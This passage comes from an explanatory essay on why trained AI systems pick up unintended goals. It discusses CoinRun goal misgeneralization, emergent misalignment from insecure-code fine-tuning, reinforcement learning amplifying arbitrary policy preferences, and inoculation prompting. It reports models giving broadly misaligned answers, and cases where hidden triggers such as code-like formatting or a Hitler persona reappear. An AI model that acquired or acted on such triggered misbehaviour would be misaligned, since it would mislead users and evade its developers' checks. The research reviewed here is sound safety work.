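Training can be ambiguous in the same way. The training data can fit several goals, and a bias in the learning process determines which one the system acquires. In a version of the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the end and typically ignored coins that researchers placed elsewhere. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to produce an agent that collected coins anywhere. The varied levels helped separate the two goals, much as well-chosen examples in a prompt can separate two tasks.

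A little evidence separating the intended goal from the wrong one may not be enough, though. Another of their agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. It trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Training had shown it that apples earned a reward and shields didn't, but preferring shields reduced its reward so little in short games that training didn't remove the preference. Agents trained on 100-step games didn't have this problem.

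Emergent misalignment from fine-tuning can also be explained as inference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes fine-tuning as revising a hidden variable, the kind of author who produced the data. Insecure code without a warning suggests a malicious or careless author. In a control experiment by Betley and colleagues, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The code was the same, but the models did not become broadly misaligned on the usual tests.

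Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, can also resemble choosing among hypotheses. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first trained a small Gemma model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob", with equal probability. Alice answered questions marked A and refused otherwise identical questions marked B, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on questions marked A, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on questions marked B.

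In a second experiment, they gave the model three policies, which answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 moved the model to the later policies, but its accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero. The model had no policy that answered in every year, so training couldn't select one, just as a posterior can't favour a task that has no prior weight. The experiments show that training can have these effects, but they don't show how often it does, because the policies were artificial.

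The analogy breaks down when two policies fit the training data equally well. Let wᵢ be the weight of policy i, rᵢ its average reward and R the average reward of the whole mixture. In Barzdukas and colleagues' simplified model of reinforcement learning, the log odds of policy i over policy j change at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − R) − wⱼ(rⱼ − R)

If both policies earn the maximum reward r*, this becomes (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − R). Any gap between their weights then widens as long as some other policy earns less than the maximum.

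Suppose two policies start with weights of 50% and 30% and each earn a reward of 1, while a third policy starts with 20% and earns nothing. The table shows the three weights once the third has fallen to 1%.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After Bayesian updating | 62% | 37% | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 21% | 1% |

Bayes' rule keeps the ratio between the two successful policies at 5 to 3, but reinforcement learning raises it to nearly 4 to 1, even though no evidence favoured either policy. A mild initial preference between goals could therefore grow during training, though it wouldn't in a prompt.

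A model can also learn different things from the same data depending on whether the data is in its prompt or used for fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash sentences describing fictional celebrities. For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description, while the other group appeared in both orders. They then tested whether the model could pick out the name of someone in the first group from a description. It was almost always right when all the sentences were in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them, because it chose names that had appeared as answers during training. The gap was smaller on other tests and nearly vanished on one of the hardest. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will generalize from fine-tuning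 data as it does from the same examples in a prompt.

Fine-tuning may damage a model as well as change how strongly it favors each goal. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning also weakens a model's ability to keep different characters distinct, which makes its responses erratic across characters. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its effects end with the context.

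A prompt is also much easier to correct. When Liu and colleagues put harmful examples in a user's message and asked Gemini to continue the pattern, 40% to 56% of its answers were misaligned. When they added a system message (which sets the rules for a conversation) describing the examples as untrusted evidence, the number of misaligned answers fell to 0 out of 105 in all four tests.

Correcting a trained model took far more, and it was harder to tell whether the correction had worked. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to the usual questions almost disappeared, but when a system prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. Misaligned answers were much more common under the code-like prompt when the two kinds of data were mixed.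 With 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% in GPT-4o and 31.2% in GPT-4.1. Without that prompt, the rates never rose above 0.4% and 2.1%, even with 90% insecure code.

### Inoculation prompting

If fine-tuning resembles inference about what the data demonstrate, changing the context of the training examples should change what the model learns from them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training a model on examples with an added instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then using the model without that instruction.

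One experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When each training example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

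The arithmetic is the same as for the duck sentence. Suppose an assistant that normally speaks English would answer in Spanish 5% of the time without being asked to, and one that normally speaks Spanish would do so 95% of the time. Each Spanish answer then favours the Spanish-speaking assistant by 19 to 1. If the prompt asks for Spanish and both assistants would comply 95% of the time, a Spanish answer favours neither, so the prior for English is unchanged. Inoculation deliberately makes the training data ambiguous and relies on the prior favouring the harmless reading.

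The same approach reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, on examples of cheating at assigned tasks, and on harmless but eccentric tastes in art and music. All three datasets normally caused some broad misalignment. A system prompt that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced this misalignment in each case, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The researchers suggest that the prompt already accounts for the apparent malice in the data, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

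Two further tests support an explanation based on what the prompt means. On insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a similar one that didn't mention them failed. In the other test, the researchers first taught a Qwen model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish and one named Alice writes in capitals. Telling the model that it was Bob then worked about as well as telling it to speak Spanish. Telling it that it was Alice worked less well than asking for capitals, so learned associations don't always carry over in full.

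Inoculation is meant to teach a model to misbehave only when a prompt asks it to, but Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models were much less selective. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which a few answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, using an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. A model trained without that prompt gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the formatting of those answers. Inoculation nearly always suppressed this when the test had no system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% when the test included the inoculation prompt. A prompt that forbade unexpected characters also brought the behaviour back at substantial rates, though results varied widely between training runs.

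*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for an invented word that marks the setting where bad behaviour belongs. The model often still gave misaligned answers when the prompt containing the word was negated.

This failure is a case of task ambiguity. Every inoculated example contained both the instruction and the bad behaviour, so the rules "misbehave when instructed to" and "misbehave when the prompt looks like this" fit the examples equally well. A prompt that forbids the behaviour is a separating input, and on such prompts the models often followed the second rule.

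Other results fit an account based on gradual training better than one based on exact inference. When GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers it had produced itself under the inoculation prompt, that prompt later led to misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with 22% when another model had written the false answers. Less surprising data did less harm, as both accounts predict. But under exact inference, data that the prompt already explains should supply almost no evidence, however much of it there is. In preliminary experiments from a companion paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the protection sometimes weakened with longer training. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction. The method also requires developers to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, since they have to describe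 it.

Varying the wording of the prompt doesn't determine which rule the model learns. The requests for insecure code in Betley and colleagues' control dataset gave many different legitimate reasons, yet GPT-4.1 models trained on them gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of unrelated questions that mentioned preparing a class. The rate for GPT-4o models was only 0.3%. Every version of the request was paired with insecure code. To separate the rules, the data would also need prompts that resemble the request but are paired with good behaviour, and developers would have to guess which resemblances matter.
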